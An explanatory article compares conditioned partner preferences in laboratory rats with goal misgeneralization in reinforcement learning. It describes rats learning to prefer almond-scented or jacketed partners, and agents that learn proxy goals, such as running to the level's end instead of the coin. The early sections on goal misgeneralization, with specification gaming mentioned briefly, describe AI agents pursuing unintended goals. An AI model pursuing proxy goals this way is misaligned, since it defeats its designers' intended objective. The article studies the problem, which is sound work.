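# Conditioned sexual preferences as evidence about goal misgeneralization

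## What are conditioned sexual preferences, and what is goal misgeneralization?

A conditioned sexual preference is a preference for a kind of partner, or for an object, that an animal acquires because some feature of that partner or object accompanied sexual reward earlier. Most of the experimental evidence comes from laboratory rats and quail. Rats whose early sexual experience is with scented partners later choose scented partners over unscented ones, although the scent only accompanied the reward and did not produce it. *Who, what, where, when (and maybe even why)?* (2012), a review of the rat work, reports that this happens in both sexes, and even with a noxious scent.

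In machine learning, goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system trained with a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the goal its designers intended. Often it pursues a feature that accompanied reward throughout training. The term is technical and implies no moral judgement of anyone's sexuality.

In both cases, reward seems to have attached to something incidental. Psychologists since Pavlov have studied when this happens in animals, which raises the question of whether the same conditions predict which AI agents will learn wrong goals. Some people who train such agents already draw on this research. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) took inspiration from models of associative learning in trying to predict what their agents would come to pursue.

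### Classical conditioning

Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that regularly came before food. Here, food is the unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that produces a response without training. The sound is the conditioned stimulus (CS), or cue, which starts out neutral and comes to produce a response because it is paired with the US. The learned response to the cue is the conditioned response.

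*Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* (Quintana, Mac Cionnaith and Pfaus, 2022) describes a sexual example, an experiment by Kippin and colleagues. Male rats copulated to ejaculation with receptive females that smelled of almond, and at other times met unscented females that were not receptive. Later, each male had free access to two receptive females, one scented and one not, and the males ejaculated preferentially with the scented one. The unconditioned stimulus is sexual reward, which *The role of orgasm in the development and shaping of partner preferences* (Coria-Avila, Herrera-Covarrubias and colleagues, 2016) defines as a state of pleasure that reinforces the behaviour leading up to it and that the animal associates with the stimuli around it. The cue is the almond odour, and the conditioned response is the males' choice of the scented female,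 which researchers call a conditioned ejaculatory preference.

On a strict textbook definition, the conditioned response should be part of the reaction that the unconditioned stimulus (US) itself produces. Salivating to a signal for food fits this definition, but choosing a partner does not clearly fit it. Eelen (2018) argues in *Classical Conditioning*, a translated essay from 1980, that the strict definition mistakes Pavlov's laboratory arrangements for the phenomenon. On Eelen's view, the animal learns a relation between two events and can show that learning in many ways.

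Nor is it enough that the two events sometimes coincide. What matters is contingency, the difference that the cue makes to the probability of the US:

- If P(US | cue) is greater than P(US | no cue), the animal comes to behave as though it expects the US when the cue appears.
- If P(US | cue) is smaller, the cue becomes inhibitory, and the animal behaves in the opposite way.
- If the two probabilities are equal, the cue acquires no new significance.

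Kippin's experiment had a group of males for each case. The males described above were rewarded only when the female smelled of almond. For other males, the scented females were unreceptive and the unscented ones receptive, and these males later preferred the unscented female. A last group met the odour on receptive and unreceptive females at random and showed no preference. Even a perfect contingency does not guarantee learning, though, because an animal that already has a good predictor of the reward tends to learn little about a new one.

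If the cue then keeps appearing without the US, the conditioned response fades, a process called extinction. In *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses*, Brom, Laan and colleagues (2014) studied extinction in men and women and pointed out that it does not seem to erase the original association. A response that has faded in one setting can come back in another, which psychologists call renewal.

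### A signal of reward, or something wanted for itself

A cue can matter to an animal because of what it predicts, but it can also become attractive in its own right, so that the animal pursues it whether or not anything follows. Eelen retells an anecdote about the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate béarnaise sauce one evening and fell ill that night with what proved to be flu. Even after Seligman learned that the flu was probably to blame, he could not stand the sauce, because it tasted bad to him and not because he expected it to make him sick.

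In the almond experiment, a male may pick the scented female because he expects reward with her, or because almond has itself become attractive. The experiment does not separate these possibilities, since they would look much the same in a test with two receptive females. Coria-Avila and colleagues combine them into a single step, in which partner cues come to evoke a representation of the reward "and thereby become desired features".

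Experiments with food show that animals can keep pursuing a cue after the reward it predicts becomes less appealing. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever that slid out for eight seconds before sugar water arrived in a receptacle elsewhere in the box. The rats did not have to touch the lever, but many did, a behaviour called sign tracking. Checking the receptacle while the lever is out is called goal tracking. Morrison and colleagues then gave one group sugar water, away from the lever, followed by a drug that made the rats ill, and those rats afterwards drank far less of it. When the lever came out again, in a session without sugar water, these rats checked the receptacle less than before. Their pursuit of the lever did not weaken, and relative to receptacle checking it rose more than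 in the control group. If they had treated the lever only as a signal that sugar water was coming, they should have lost interest in both. Every rat did some goal tracking, so the result is better evidence for two kinds of learning than for a clean division of rats into two types.

"Liked for itself" is a loose phrase for this, because an animal can want a cue without enjoying anything more than before. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews evidence that changing dopamine release alters how readily an animal approaches a cue without altering its signs of pleasure at the reward.

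Contingency may also affect liking and expectation differently. In *Dissociations between Learning Phenomena do Not Necessitate Multiple Learning Processes*, De Houwer, Mattavelli and Van Dessel (2019) told some people that a scream would follow a nonsense word on 80% of the word's appearances, and others that it would follow on 50%. In the first of two experiments, with 181 participants, the average expectation of a scream was 6.4 on a nine-point scale at 80% and 5.2 at 50%. The percentage did not affect how much people disliked the word. These participants only read about the pairings, and a scream is very different from sexual reward, but De Houwer and colleagues note that earlier studies with real pairings had also found little effect of contingency on liking.

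If the same held for sexual cues, often encountering a cue without reward would lower the expectation of reward but leave the liking for the cue mostly unchanged. The results from Kippin's random group suggest otherwise, since those males had encountered almond scent with reward and still showed no preference for it. But they had also encountered the scent on unreceptive females, and that bad association may have cancelled the good one.

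### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. The agent has a policy, a rule that takes in what it observes and returns an action. The policy is now usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to the result of each action. In the mazes that Brown and Young used, reaching a goal object such as a red cross earns 1 point and every other move loses 0.1. During three million moves of training, the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely. Each attempt uses a new maze, but the same procedure generates every maze and the goal object stays the same. The range of situations that training draws on is called the training distribution. A maze with two unfamiliar objects lies outside it, and the training reward does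 not constrain what the agent does there.

### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

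They call the reward used in training the intended objective, R, and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to optimise the behavioural objective, R′. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little R in a changed environment because it continues to act capably in pursuit of R′. The difficulty is to say what "in pursuit of" means, since almost any string of movements fits some goal or other. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path an agent takes:

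- P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) · P(R), summed over possible reward functions R. This is how probable the path is if something goal-directed produced it.
- P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) · P(d), summed over possible fixed rules d. This is how probable the path is if something with no goal produced it.

If the agent earns little reward in the new environment and the first probability is larger on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. An agent that blunders around or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

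*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that applies to any learning system. It adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it perform the task well. In one example, an agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it had never been rewarded for following. The definition requires only that the agent's behaviour fit a goal, not that the agent contain a representation of that goal or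 a "desire" for it.

Goal misgeneralization refers only to cases where the training reward is correct. If designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits the flaw, the problem is usually called specification gaming.

A correct reward can still produce a wrong goal. Training selects settings of the network by their score on the training data, and two settings that score equally well there can behave differently elsewhere. Which one emerges depends on what the network learns most easily and partly on chance, such as the random values it starts from. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of a proxy goal, which calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not after deployment. A distinguishing case is a training situation in which the two goals would earn different rewards. Without such cases, the reward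 cannot favour one goal over the other.

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it later. They call both conditions weak because most realistic tasks meet them, but say that meeting them does not guarantee a wrong goal. The conditions also don't determine which of the available proxies an agent will learn, or how readily. Conditioning researchers have been studying nearly the same question in animals, asking which cues they learn and how readily.

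### Reproductive success, innate reward and learned preference

Comparisons between animals and AI often fail to distinguish three things. The first is reproductive success, which natural selection acted on. The second is innate reward, which selection built and which consists of the events that a nervous system treats as rewarding without prior learning. The third is the preference that an individual learns from that reward during its life.

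| | Male rat in the almond experiment | Agent in the coin game |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the reward | Reproductive success, by way of natural selection | The designers' purpose |
| The reward | The state after ejaculation | Points for reaching the coin |
| What the individual came to pursue | Partners that smell of almond | The end of the level |

Langosco and colleagues skip the middle row when they illustrate proxy goals with human evolution. They write that evolution optimises for genetic fitness, yet people care more about food or love than about their number of descendants. But number of descendants was never the signal that trained any individual brain, so nobody learns to enjoy rich food as a proxy for having descendants. Selection made much of the pleasure in food part of the innate reward.

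The step from reproductive success to innate reward concerns which reward function an animal is born with. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness, and describes evolution as slowly bringing the two into line. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, observe that an engineer provides an artificial agent's reward function, whereas an animal's motivation ultimately comes from evolution. They also doubt that an animal's drives add up to one number to maximise, since a drive often works more like a minimum that the animal has to meet. A mismatch between fitness and innate reward resembles a badly specified reward, so it is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization. The mismatch need not be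 a defect. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and others which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better on the true measure when they train on a proxy for it.

Innate rewards give rise to learned preferences within one lifetime. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how the researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. A mostly hardwired "steering" subsystem sets the reward signals, and a learning subsystem, a bit like a neural network with random starting values, learns from them.

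In male rats, much of the evidence suggests that the reward comes just after ejaculation. Quintana and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ågmo and Berenfeld put males, right after they ejaculated, into the side of a box they had liked less. The males came to prefer that side, but males first given naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, did not. The reward isn't specific to almond or to one side of a box, so a rat with a different history would have a different preference.

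The conditioning experiments study this step from innate reward to learned preference. Goal misgeneralization concerns the same step in an AI agent, where the reward is correct by definition but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. The goal is wrong because it differs from what the agent's designers intended. A rat has no designers, and whether its preference is an error in any comparable sense is disputed. We can still compare the conditions under which such preferences and goals form. Among animals, experimenters have worked out these conditions most closely in rats.

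## How do rats learn to prefer partners with a particular scent or jacket?

Rats mate in many short bouts, and the female largely controls their timing. A receptive female turns towards a male and then runs off, which usually gets him to chase her. He mounts, penetrates her for less than a second and dismounts. After several of these penetrations, called intromissions, he ejaculates, rests for a few minutes and starts again. Pfaus, Scardochio and colleagues (2016), in *Do rats have orgasms?*, put the usual limit at six to ten ejaculations, after which a male cannot mate fully for three or four days.

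A male rat that has half an hour with two females can mount both and ejaculate several times, so experimenters look at which female he ejaculates with first and how often he ejaculates with each.

### The almond experiment

The basic experiment comes from James Pfaus's laboratory at Concordia University in Montreal. Kippin et al. (1998), in *Olfactory conditioning of sexual behavior in the male rat (Rattus norvegicus)*, varied whether the females that a male met in training smelled of almond and whether they were sexually receptive. The experimenters painted the odour on the back of the female's neck and around her anus and genitals. Males in the paired group had ten sessions with scented, receptive females.

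Quintana Zunino's (2018) doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, *The Role of Brain Opioid Transmission in the Conditioned Ejaculatory Preference*, describes the procedure in more detail. The experimenters remove the females' ovaries and make them receptive by injecting oestradiol two days before each session and progesterone four hours before. Sessions are four days apart. In the almond experiments, each male met a randomly chosen female every time, so he had little chance to form an attachment to one individual. On the test day, he spent five minutes alone in an open arena a little over a metre square. Two receptive females, only one of them scented with almond, then joined him for half an hour.

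The paired males preferred the scented female, and the random group showed no preference. Males that had smelled almond only on unreceptive females chose the unscented female, and so did males whose receptive partners had been unscented.

If almond attracted rats without any training, or made the females wearing it bolder, all the males should have preferred the scented female, but some chose the unscented one. Familiarity does not explain the paired males' choice either, because the males that had met almond on unreceptive females knew the smell well and still ejaculated with the unscented female.

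The random group is the key test of whether contingency matters. These males had also ejaculated with females that smelled of almond, so if pairing alone were enough, they should have shown at least a weak preference for the scented female.

The comparison is imperfect for two reasons. The random males had also met almond on females that refused them. And if the paired and random males mated equally often in training, only about half of the random males' matings involved almond, so they had fewer pairings as well as a lower contingency. A group that met only receptive females, half of them scented, would have separated these possibilities, because almond would not have predicted receptivity and no scented female would have refused them.

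Pairing a scent with reward has a fairly narrow effect on males. According to Quintana Zunino, paired males typically mount and penetrate the two females almost at random and show a preference only in which one they ejaculate with. Training with scented, unreceptive females has a broader effect. Males trained this way tend to avoid the scented female in the test, and can reject her altogether, even though she is now plainly receptive. They often direct more of their mounts and intromissions to the other female as well.

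### The same design in females

Female rats also learn to prefer a scented partner, but experimenters have to arrange the reward differently because mating is much more rewarding to a female when she controls its timing, which is called paced copulation. In the usual set-up, a clear partition divides the chamber. It has holes that are big enough for her but too small for the male, so she can leave him and come back when she likes. Without the partition, the male is more likely to set the pace.

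In the almond version, each female had four paced sessions with the partition and four unpaced sessions without it, all with sexually active males. For one group, the males smelled of almond in the paced sessions. For another, they smelled of almond in the unpaced sessions, and for a third, the odour had no consistent relation to the partition. Coria-Avila and colleagues reported that only the females that had experienced almond during paced copulation later preferred an almond-scented male. They solicited him more and more often received their first ejaculation from him. The males in the test were unfamiliar, so the females had again learned about a feature rather than an individual.

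The random group here partly addresses the problem in the male experiment. These females had never smelled almond on a partner that refused to mate, and they still did not come to prefer it, so a history of outright refusal is evidently not needed to prevent the preference. The problem partly remains because unpaced copulation may also have been unpleasant.

Coria-Avila, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Conditioned partner preference in female rats for strain of male*, used the male's strain as the cue instead of an odour. Over ten sessions, some females had paced copulation with Wistar males, which are albino, and unpaced copulation with Long-Evans males, which are pigmented. Others had the reverse. In the test, the experimenters tethered one male of each strain in opposite corners of an open arena and let the female move freely between them. Females solicited the male of the strain paired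 with pacing more than the other male, and most received their first ejaculation from him. The preference was stronger when the paced partner was of the female's own strain. The experimenters concluded that females start out preferring their own strain and that sexual reward can switch the preference to the other one. The almond odour starts out more or less neutral, so learning to prefer it doesn't require overcoming an existing preference.

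Parada and others trained sexually inexperienced females without a male present. They gave the females clitoral stimulation at intervals beside a gauze pad that smelled of almond, and no stimulation beside an unscented pad. Quintana and colleagues report that when these females later had a choice of two males, they solicited the scented one more and showed stronger lordosis, the arched posture that allows a male to penetrate, with him. But they did not selectively choose him for his ejaculations. Quintana and colleagues suggest that this preference may depend on stimulation of the vagina and cervix.

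When experimenters stimulated a female rat next to a scented male that she could see but not reach, she developed no preference for him. Parada's team attributed this to sexual inhibition. If they are right, a cue and stimulation can occur together without becoming associated as the experimenter intends.

### How arbitrary can the cue be?

Almond is a harmless smell, but rats have an untrained aversion to cadaverine, a compound in the odour of rotting flesh, and try to bury objects that smell of it. In an experiment that Quintana Zunino credits to Pfaus, Kippin and Centeno's review *Conditioning and sexual behavior* (2001), males had repeated sessions with receptive females that smelled of cadaverine. The experimenters then presented a wooden dowel with the same smell. Males that had never mated with such females ran away from the dowel at once or tried to bury it. The trained males quickly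 approached it and responded to it as something attractive.

The dowel test differs from a choice between two females because no partner was in view. The males were interested in either the smell itself or whatever it led them to expect, and the result does not distinguish between the two. It does show that a cue can attract a male when no female is carrying it. It also shows that the learning can reverse an innate reaction, not just give meaning to a neutral cue.

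Males, like females, have learned to prefer a pigmented or an albino partner when that strain accompanied the reward. The two strains look different, but Quintana and colleagues caution that they may also smell different, so the experiment does not show whether the males relied on sight or smell.

The laboratory used a tethering jacket as a cue that rats don't normally encounter. The jacket is made of stretchy fabric, covers the upper body, leaves the forelegs free and fastens across the back with Velcro. The thesis reports two experiments with each sex in which the partner wore the jacket. These experiments also appeared in a 2019 journal article, *Conditioned Partner Preference in Male and Female Rats for a Somatosensory Cue*. Every rat had 14 half-hour sessions, four days apart, and then a test with two receptive partners, one in a jacket and one without.

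In the first experiment with males, one group mated only with jacketed females and the other only with unjacketed ones. In the second, every male had seven sessions with receptive females and seven with unreceptive ones. The receptive females wore the jacket for one group, and the unreceptive females wore it for the other.

In the second experiment with females, one group could pace copulation with intact males in jackets, and met castrated males without jackets in a chamber with no partition. For the other group, the castrated males wore the jackets. The table gives the number of rats whose first ejaculation in the test came with the jacketed partner.

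| | Jacket went with reward | No jacket went with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Males, first experiment | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Males, second experiment | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Females, second experiment | 12 of 18 | 7 of 19 |

Nine out of 15 is close to an even split, and the difference between the two groups in the first male experiment could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.14). The males did not ejaculate more often with the jacketed female either, and both groups mounted the unjacketed one more. Quintana Zunino concludes that these males preferred the jacketed female and had significantly more ejaculations with her, but the statistics in the thesis do not support this. Live Science's *Why Men Love Lingerie*, a news report on an early version of the work, also reported that males preferred jacketed females, and Quintana (2022), in *Hearing, touching, and multisensory integration during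 mate choice*, repeats the claim without qualification.

The second male experiment is better evidence. The two groups made different first choices, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Males trained with the jacket paired with reward first ejaculated with the jacketed female after about 8 minutes on average, compared with about 16 for the other female. The total number of ejaculations with each female still did not differ reliably. In a later experiment in the thesis, 17 males had the same training but were injected with salt water before each session. They also ejaculated sooner with the jacketed female, after about 9 minutes compared with 15, and averaged 1.8 ejaculations with her and 1.2 with the other, a difference just short of statistical significance. The effect seems real but modest, and it shows more clearly in which female the male chooses first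 than in his behavior over the whole half hour.

The second procedure may have worked better because the jacket distinguished females that would mate from females that would not. In the first experiment, males in the jacket group had never met a partner without a jacket, so nothing in their training set the jacket apart from the other features of a receptive female. But the second procedure also taught males that a female without a jacket would not mate. A male that went to the jacketed female may therefore have been drawn to the jacket, or may have been avoiding the female without one.

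The first jacket experiment with females compared only paced and unpaced copulation, with 19 rats in each group, and produced no preference on any measure. In the second experiment, which added castrated males, females that had experienced reward with the jacket received an average of 2.3 ejaculations from the jacketed male and 1.4 from the other. Females with the opposite training received 1.2 and 1.9. The difference in first choices was in the same direction but not quite significant (p = 0.07). The females' solicitations did not change, nor did any other courtship behavior the experimenters counted, whereas solicitation had been one of the main behaviors to change in the experiments with almond scent and with strain.

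Quintana Zunino suggests that males notice the jacket more because a male presses his head against it at every mount, while a female rarely touches the upper body of the male behind her. This is plausible and might explain why females courted jacketed males no more than others. But it may not be needed to explain a sex difference in learning, because in both sexes only the second experiment produced a reliable preference.

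### When the male wears the jacket

Pfaus, Erickson and Talianakis (2013), in *Somatosensory conditioning of sexual arousal and copulatory behavior in the male rat*, put the jacket on the male instead. Males had their first ten matings either with the jacket on or without it. In a final test, half of each group wore it.

Three of the four combinations mated normally, but the males that had always worn the jacket did worse when tested without it. Significantly fewer of them ejaculated, and those that did took longer to mount, penetrate and ejaculate, and ejaculated fewer times. Before the female arrived, they also ran less between the levels of the chamber, which is how experienced males search it. This suggests that they were less interested from the start, not just less able to perform.

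A change of conditions alone does not explain this, since the males that wore the jacket for the first time in the test had no trouble. Males that learned to mate in a jacket may still have come to rely on how it felt against the body. A second experiment makes that less likely to be the full explanation. One group of males wore the jacket with receptive females and went without it with unreceptive ones, while another group did the reverse. In the test, all the males wore the jacket and were paired with a receptive female. Those that had learned to associate the jacket with refusal searched less, ejaculated less and took longer to do so. Both groups had worn the jacket in training, so the difference seems to come from whether they had worn it with receptive or unreceptive females.

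Pfaus, Erickson and Talianakis present this as a model of how a fetish develops. It resembles a fetish in that an object became nearly necessary for normal arousal. But the males could never seek out or choose the jacket, and wearing it did not make them perform better than males that had never worn one. The first experiment found a deficit when the jacket was missing, which differs from the preference that males showed for almond-scented females.

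### How far the evidence depends on one laboratory

Nearly all of these experiments come from Pfaus's laboratory. Pfaus co-wrote the original almond paper, the strain study in females and the jacket studies, and supervised Quintana Zunino's thesis. Researchers who continued the work elsewhere mostly trained or collaborated there. Nafissa Ismail, whose thesis at Concordia was *Role of Context, Arousal, and Female Availability* (2008), moved to the University of Ottawa, and Genaro Coria-Avila works at the Universidad Veracruzana in Mexico. They have since published *Conditioned same-sex partner preference and testosterone levels in male rats* (2016) with Díaz-Estrada, Tecamachaltzi-Silvarán and colleagues.

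There is no known independent replication of the scent or jacket preference, and no known failed attempt by an unconnected group. The recorded failures come from the laboratory itself. No preference formed in the first jacket experiments, when females could not reach the scented male, or when males were given almond training in a chamber whose partition had four holes instead of one. Reporting these failures counts in the laboratory's favour. Still, each jacket group had 15 to 19 animals and there were several measures to choose from, so an independent replication would make the result more convincing.

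Findings from other laboratories make the almond result more plausible, though they do not replicate it. Graham and Desjardins showed in 1980 that a wintergreen odour previously paired with copulation raised luteinizing hormone and testosterone in male rats. This makes it likely that a neutral smell can acquire sexual significance, but they measured hormones, not partner choice. Ågmo and Berenfeld's place-preference experiment supports the claim that ejaculation is rewarding, and Domjan's work shows sexual learning about artificial objects in quail, a very different animal.

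Before the almond experiment, *Infantile experience with suckling odors determines adult sexual behavior in male rats* (1986) described an experiment in which researchers put a lemon scent on the nipples and genital area of nursing mothers. The pups did not meet the scent again until they were about 100 days old, when it affected how the males mated. Ménard and others, whose work Quintana and colleagues review, got a similar result by gently stroking pups on lemon-scented bedding. As adults, the males ejaculated preferentially with a lemon-scented female the first time they mated. The reward in these experiments was milk or touch, so an odour may not need to accompany sex to influence a later choice of partner.

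## Under what conditions does the preference form in rats, and when does it fail?

When a male rat mates, the reward could be the chase, the brief penetrations, the ejaculation, or the few quiet minutes afterward. His arousal at the time and his earlier experience may also matter. Experimenters have varied each of these to see when he comes to prefer the scent his partner happened to carry.

### The minutes after ejaculation

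Kippin and Pfaus (2001), in *The development of olfactory conditioned ejaculatory preferences in the male rat I*, varied how far mating progressed between male rats and almond-scented females. Two groups ejaculated, one once per session and the other twice, and stayed with the scented female until they began mating again. A third group ejaculated but spent the minutes afterwards away from her. A fourth had at most five intromissions and did not ejaculate. After nine sessions, only the males that had stayed with the scented female after ejaculating preferred a scented female in the test.

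In a second experiment, the males mated with unscented females and then spent time near a scented female they could not reach. Those that had ejaculated came to prefer the scent, but those that had stopped at five intromissions did not. Coria-Avila and colleagues describe the procedure as replacing one female with another during the rest period, and conclude that this alone is enough to form a preference.

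The scent did not have to be part of the sex for the preference to form. It arrived after ejaculation, so it could not have caused ejaculation or signaled that it was coming. Animals usually learn poorly about a signal that comes after the event, so this result would be odd if ejaculation were the reward. It makes more sense if the reward is the state that follows ejaculation, since the scent was present during that state. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained have no obvious equivalent. Their training strengthens actions that led to points, so it would not reinforce a preference for a feature that first appeared after the last point of an attempt.

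Ejaculation may matter less to a male that has never experienced it. Quintana Zunino describes an experiment in which Tenk and others paired one side of a box with either intromissions or ejaculation. Sexually inexperienced males came to prefer the paired side in both cases, but experienced males did so only when it was paired with ejaculation. Intromissions without ejaculation can apparently be rewarding at first, but much less so once the male has experienced ejaculation.

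One session is not normally enough to produce a partner preference. Kippin, Samaha and colleagues (2001) compared one, five and nine sessions in *The development of olfactory conditioned ejaculatory preferences in the male rat. II*. Males showed no preference after one session, but five half-hour sessions with several ejaculations each were enough, so the minimum could be anywhere from two to five.

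### Sex without the reward signal

If the state after ejaculation is the reward, a drug that removes that state should prevent the preference even in a male that mates normally. The opioid blocker naloxone is a good candidate because ejaculation raises the brain's own opioid levels. According to Pfaus and colleagues, naloxone dulls the pleasure of orgasm in men.

In Ågmo and Berenfeld's experiment, naloxone kept males from learning to prefer the side of the box they were in after ejaculating, but pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, did not. When given without mating, pimozide had no effect, but morphine, which activates opioid receptors, shifted the males' preference.

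Ismail and others then carried out the almond training with similar drugs. They injected the males with salt water, naloxone or flupenthixol, another dopamine blocker, before each of ten sessions with a scented, receptive female. In the final test, the males given salt water or flupenthixol preferred the scented female. Those given naloxone preferred the unscented one and, Quintana Zunino adds, avoided copulating with the scented one. Quintana and colleagues point out that the naloxone males had nevertheless ejaculated repeatedly with scented females during training.

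This is the best evidence that the preference depends on the reward and is not a habit left by the behaviour. Males in the naloxone and salt-water groups had mated in the same way with females that had the same scent. If mating with scented females were enough to create the preference, both groups should have formed it. The main difference between the groups was whether opioids could act in the male's brain, and this reversed the choice.

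But it is less clear why the choice reversed instead of becoming random. Novelty could be one reason. *Naloxone disrupts the induction of partner preference by paced copulation* notes that researchers generally believe male rats to be more aroused by a novel female than by a familiar one. The unscented female was the less familiar kind, so without a learned preference for almond to oppose it, the males' ordinary preference for novelty might have led them to choose her.

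Quintana Zunino repeated the experiment with the tethering jacket. Seventeen males received naloxone before seven sessions with receptive females in jackets, and salt water before seven sessions with unreceptive females without jackets. They were then tested without naloxone, with one jacketed and one unjacketed female, both receptive. On average, they first ejaculated with the unjacketed female after about nine and a half minutes, and with the jacketed one after about 19. They also had more intromissions with the unjacketed female, 17 compared with 13. Novelty doesn't explain these differences, because the males had already met females without jackets in training, where every one had refused them.

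Quintana and colleagues propose that mating without opioid reward produces a state of "non-reward", which the male associates with his partner. But unrewarding sex should leave him no worse off than refusal does. Perhaps arousal without the usual reward is frustrating, or perhaps naloxone is unpleasant in itself. Neither experiment can separate these explanations, because the males received naloxone only in sessions with the cue, so the scent or jacket was paired with the drug as reliably as with sex. A group that encountered the cue under naloxone without mating would help separate them. The reversal is still evidence against habit, but it may result from both losing a reward and experiencing something unpleasant.

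The effect also depends on where in the brain naloxone acts. When researchers infused it into the medial preoptic area, a region that controls male copulation, males again shifted to the other female. When they infused it into the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons originate, the males had no preference. Quintana and colleagues suggest that the first region registers how good the sex was, while the second helps direct attention to cues that predict it. This fits the results, but two infusion sites are limited evidence for such a division.

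Naloxone has a similar effect in females. Coria-Avila and others injected it before each session of paced copulation, and the females learned to prefer neither an almond-scented male nor a male of the strain they had mated with. In the final test, these females solicited males less and rejected both more often, even though they had the hormones that normally make a female receptive. Male prairie voles, which normally form lasting bonds with a mate, preferred an unfamiliar female if they had lived and mated with the familiar one while receiving naltrexone, a longer-acting opioid blocker. Burkett and others ran the vole experiment outside Pfaus's group, so the evidence that opioids are important comes from more than one laboratory.

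Dopamine is harder to rule out than the pimozide result suggests. Coria-Avila and colleagues cite an experiment in which drugs that block D1 dopamine receptors prevented males from learning a place preference after ejaculation. In females, flupenthixol prevented a preference for almond-scented males but not for males of a particular strain. Coria-Avila and colleagues suggest that a female needs dopamine to learn about an arbitrary smell but not about more natural features of a male. If so, the sexes must differ, because males given flupenthixol learned about the almond smell normally.

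Researchers have also tried adding a reward signal. Injections of morphine or oxytocin, a hormone the brain releases during sex, can induce a preference when they accompany a male's first exposure to scented females. Quintana and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ménard and others gave males oxytocin, vasopressin (a related hormone) or salt water before their first mating to ejaculation. At their second mating, the males could choose between two females, and only those given oxytocin preferred the scented one. The preference was weak but statistically significant, and it appeared after a single session, which is not normally enough.

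In this experiment, oxytocin added to the reward of ejaculation rather than replacing it. Morphine replaced it more clearly in the place-preference box, although those males learned about a place, not a partner. Together with the naloxone results, the morphine result suggests that the right chemical signal can make a cue attractive without sex, and that sex without that signal does not make the cue attractive.

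### Arousal and frustration

A more enjoyable setting does not always produce a stronger partner preference. Given a choice, males seem to prefer a chamber whose partition has four holes to one with a single hole. Yet Ismail and others found that males trained with almond-scented females in the one-hole chamber came to prefer the scent, while those trained in the four-hole chamber did not, even though they ejaculated in every session.

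With only one hole, the female took longer to return, so the males waited longer between intromissions and had more of them before each ejaculation. Coria-Avila and colleagues infer that these males were more aroused and that the reward after ejaculation has more effect when arousal has built up first. A drug experiment gives this some support, because males given 8-OH-DPAT, which makes rats ejaculate very quickly, did not develop a place preference from ejaculating.

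But changing the number of holes altered more than arousal. Males in the one-hole chamber also had more contact with the scent before each ejaculation and more time to attend to the scented female. And if males liked the four-hole chamber for itself, they may have associated the reward with the place and so learned less about the partner. Quintana and colleagues write that results in females were similar, but a single hole is not necessary for females, since those in the original almond experiment learned their preference in a chamber with four holes.

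The more striking failure in females came when they received clitoral stimulation near a scented male behind a wire-mesh screen rather than beside a scented pad. Quintana and colleagues report that these females later preferred the unscented male, soliciting him and receiving their ejaculations from him.

The females chose against almond, seemingly because stimulation near an unreachable male was frustrating and they came to associate the scent with that frustration. Distraction by the sight and natural smell of the male seems a less likely explanation, because it should have left them indifferent to almond. Whether an event is rewarding appears to depend on what else the animal wants at that moment.

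The males in Kippin and Pfaus's second experiment also could not reach the scented partner, but they did learn to prefer her scent. They had just ejaculated and would not have been ready to mate again for several minutes. One guess is that an unreachable partner frustrates only an aroused animal, but no single experiment has compared the two situations.

### Earlier experience with sex or with the scent

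Almost all of these rats were sexually inexperienced when training began, and almond was new to them. Quintana Zunino's thesis tested whether these conditions matter. In one experiment, males ejaculated either once or five times with unscented females before ten sessions with scented ones. In the other, males spent either one or five half-hour periods with an almond-scented gauze pad, without a female present, before the same ten sessions. The table shows which female each male ejaculated with first in the final test.

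| Before ten sessions with scented females | First ejaculation in the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 16 with the scented female |
| One ejaculation with an unscented female | Even split, 8 and 8 |
| Five ejaculations with unscented females | Near-even split, 9 and 7 |
| One exposure to almond alone | 11 of 16 with the scented female |
| Five exposures to almond alone | Near-even split, 8 and 7 |

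Quintana Zunino concludes that even one earlier ejaculation with an unscented female prevented male rats from forming a preference for almond scent, and that five exposures to the scent alone also prevented it, but a single exposure did not.

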